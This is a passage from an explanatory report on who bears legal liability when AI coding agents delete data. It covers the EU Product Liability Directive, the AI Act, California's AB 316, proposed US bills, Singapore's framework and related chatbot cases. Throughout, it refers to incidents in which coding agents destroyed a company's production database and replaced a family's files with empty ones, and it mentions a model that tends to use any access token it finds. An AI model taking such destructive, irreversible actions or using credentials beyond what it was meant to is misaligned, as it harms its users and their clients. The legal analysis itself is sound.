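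A cyber policy is more likely to pay for restoring data. But many such policies were written for hacking and system failures, and a coding agent deleting a database with a valid token doesn't clearly count as either. Claims from the customer's own clients, such as the car-rental firms that lost bookings, would fit better under professional liability cover for technology companies. A business that gives agents access to production should ask its insurer in writing whether each policy covers a deletion by software the business chose to run, using credentials that worked as intended.

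## What the law says: the EU Product Liability Directive and other rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect on 9 December 2026. It will give a private person in the EU who loses family files to a coding agent a claim that the vendor's terms can't exclude. Companies won't get this claim, so one that loses its customer database must still rely mainly on its contract. In the United States, California has ruled out one defence, and members of Congress have drafted several bills on developers' liability. No court is known to have decided a claim over damage by a coding agent.

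### Coding agents as products

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product has to pay for the damage the product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The previous directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software both on the user's computer and in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A coding agent sold by subscription is therefore a product. Free open-source software developed outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

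A claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Warnings alone don't make an unsafe product safe, so a notice that the agent can make mistakes would not by itself rule out a defect. Courts must also take foreseeable misuse into account, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A claimant could compare that lapse to approving a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones, as most of Anthropic's hired testers did. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

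Vendors can argue that people know agents make mistakes and so may not be entitled to expect perfection. A better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective, so a vendor can sell a model that deletes fewer files by mistake without admitting that its predecessor was faulty. Courts have not yet decided how often an agent may delete the wrong files before it counts as defective.

### The start date and national laws

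The directive's published text applies the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports a correction to "after 8 December", which includes products placed on the market on the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The December 2026 date is hard to apply to software that changes every week. Claude Code and Cursor were on sale long before then, and an ordinary update doesn't bring them under the new rules, but a "substantial modification" does. Unless other safety rules define the term, it means a change to the product's performance, purpose or type that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment and that alters or increases the danger. A claimant might argue that adding a much more capable model, or replacing permission prompts with an automatic check, is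 such a change. Vendors will probably argue that both are routine updates.

The directive also depends on national laws, because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a company. When Reed Smith counted, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting theirs. Another 12 countries had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Some of the drafts have probably passed since. In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough to help a claimant.

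### When one company makes the model and another the tool

If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, the claimant can sue the maker of the product, the maker of the component or both. For example, if an Anthropic model made Cursor's agent defective, the claimant could sue Anysphere, Anthropic or both. The two companies would be jointly and severally liable, so the claimant could recover the full amount from either one, but only once.

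Suppose a family loses €3,000 and sues only Anysphere. Anysphere pays the full €3,000 and can then try to recover part of it from Anthropic under national law. If a court attributed 40% of the responsibility to Anthropic's model, Anthropic would owe Anysphere €1,200. The family doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end or prove which company was more at fault. The directive forbids contracts that limit liability to the injured person, but it has no general ban on such limits between companies, so a cap in Anthropic's terms might still reduce what Anysphere recovers.

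A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions. Anthropic could use this defence if Cursor's system prompt had caused the model's error. Anysphere would still owe the family the full amount.

Customers who connect a model with their own API key may lose this advantage. A manufacturer doesn't become responsible for another company's component just by making the connection possible or recommending a brand. These customers might then have to show whether the harness or the model was defective, and sue the right company.

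It is less certain whether the directive covers a hosting company such as Railway, because it includes software supplied as a service but excludes services as such. A vendor can't reduce what it owes an injured person by arguing that the host should have delayed the deletion, but it can argue that the injured person was negligent. The directive's example is someone who fails to install a safety update, and a vendor would probably say the same of a user who switched off every permission prompt.

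### Evidence that the vendor holds

After the PocketOS deletion, outsiders couldn't establish which permission settings had been on. Under the directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For a coding agent, this could include the permission settings, the session log, the system prompt and the automatic check's decision on the command. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form people can understand.

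If a defendant fails to disclose such evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent might also meet this test if it replaces a family's documents with empty files while tidying them, as Codex and Claude Code did in every run of the iCloud replication by Wang and colleagues.

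Less obvious cases may depend on how a model works internally. If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. This does not require explaining the AI system's inner workings. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold for claimants than the directive's "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with EU law.

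A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Model providers would struggle to prove this for overeager deletions, because they have published tests of that behaviour. A vendor that controls its product's updates cannot avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

Claimants have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Cursor's terms allow one or two years from the event itself.

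### A family's photographs and a company's database

The directive covers deleted data, but only some of it:

| What the agent deletes | Claim under the directive |
| --- | --- |
| A family's photographs, with no other copy | Yes, for financial loss; for distress only where national law allows it |
| The same photographs, with a free backup | Usually none, because the family has no financial loss |
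| Pictures that a freelance photographer uses both privately and for work | No |
| A company's booking records | No |

Even a successful claim may be small. If a recovery firm charges €900 to restore the photographs, the family can claim that amount. If the photographs can't be restored, the family can claim almost nothing for their market value, and national law decides whether it gets anything for their sentimental value.

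PocketOS could not have claimed under the directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. Even a sole trader could not have claimed for the same loss, because the data was used for professional purposes. EU legislators excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. Drivers who found no record of their car bookings would have had no claim either, because financial loss alone is not enough.

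The exclusion covers most of the incidents that have drawn public attention. Of the six described earlier, only the two Reddit users' losses might have qualified for compensation, and only if they had occurred in the EU under the new rules and the data had no professional use.

A company can still sue for breach of contract, usually up to the vendor's liability cap. It can also sue for negligence, but it has to prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care, and courts in many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property is often unsettled. EU rules on misleading advertising protect businesses as well as consumers, though national law decides whether a misled business receives compensation.

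The European Commission had proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for companies as well as individuals to prove fault in AI cases. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI. Regulators can fine those that break it, but it doesn't create a right to compensation. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system professionally. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic was the provider of the model, Anysphere was the provider of the agent, and PocketOS was the deployer. Hosting alone didn't give Railway a role under the Act.

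Most of the AI Act's demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the instructions, appoint competent people to supervise the systems and keep the logs for at least six months. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, but not programming, so these rules don't apply to an ordinary coding agent. If a company turned one into a tool for ranking job applicants, the rules could apply, and the company could become the provider of the resulting system.

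The AI Act applies to coding agents through the models they use. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same month, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

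### California's rule and the bills in Congress

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Since 1 January 2026, these defendants can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a car-rental firm sued in California over its lost bookings, the rule would apply to Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS.

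The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and blame others, so PocketOS could blame Railway for not having a delay. Supporters argued in a letter to the governor, hosted by the University of San Diego (2025), that even opponents agreed with the principle, which suggests that the law changes little.

Foreseeability may matter more. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), warns that courts may struggle with systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. A vendor that can't argue that the agent acted by itself may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. That argument is now weak for the deletion of live data, since users have reported such deletions hundreds of times and vendors test for them.

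The federal SAFE AI Act would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs presents the proposal as a minimum that states may exceed (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so California could keep its own rule.

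The meaning of "third parties" could determine how much the draft helps after an accident with a coding agent. The car-rental firms would probably qualify because they had not set the agent to work, but PocketOS might not because it was the agent's user. Only one Republican publicly backs the draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

Other proposals have less to do with accidental deletions. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want both developers and operators of agents to face civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The White House also prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but experts cited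 in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) doubt that existing US law covers agents acting on their own.

### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for organisations that use AI agents. It recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy before deployment, naming the people accountable for it, testing and monitoring it, and training its users. It also recommends that people approve significant steps, especially irreversible ones.

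A court or business partner could use the framework to judge whether a company took reasonable care, although it gives nobody a new right to sue. A company that gave an agent unrestricted production credentials and kept no separate backup would find it hard to show that it had followed the framework's advice.

### The nearest court cases

There is no ruling on coding agents to follow, but two decisions about chatbots give some guidance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a refund. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The deployer was liable to its own customer, as PocketOS might be to a car-rental firm. The tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot's supplier should share the cost.

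*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. The judge also allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component, which resembles how the EU treats a model inside a tool. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Because the case involved a death, the ruling doesn't show that an American court would accept a product liability claim for a company's deleted data.

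### Who should be liable

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would place liability first on developers of the most advanced models. Its proposed state law treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. The institute stresses developers' ability to test and safeguard the underlying model. Tool vendors and customers can't retrain a model that tends to use any access token it finds. The proposal would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses, though distributors and deployers could still be jointly liable for their part in the harm.

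The objection is that a model provider often can't see what a command will destroy. Some proposals would protect developers for broader reasons. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers that disclose how they train and specify their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reports. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill would not apply to an ordinary database deletion.

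Crane directed most of his complaint at his tool vendor and his host. The case for making the tool vendor pay first is that it chooses the model, writes the permission rules and sells the finished product. The EU directive lets private claimants seek compensation from the vendor, and leaves the vendor to recover part of the money from the model provider. But a small vendor may be unable to inspect the model or negotiate fair terms with a much larger model provider.

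Vendors' contracts place most of the loss on the deployer, and Amazon similarly blamed user error for the Kiro outage. The deployer controls the agent's access and the backups, and might neglect both if vendors paid for every loss. But deployers can do little about faults in a model or harness that they can't inspect.

Several American proposals would divide liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek repayment.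 Injured people would be more likely to be compensated, but a small business might have to pay for a defect it had no means of finding.

Joint liability with a right of recourse suits these accidents best when the injured person had no control over the agent. That person can't tell whether the model, the harness or the access rules failed, while the companies have the logs and can divide the liability among themselves afterwards. The case for joint liability is weaker when the injured party is a deployer that could have protected itself with a cheap backup, and a court should be able to reduce the deployer's compensation if it didn't. The American proposals focus more on developers and deployers than on hosting companies, although a host can do much to limit the damage.
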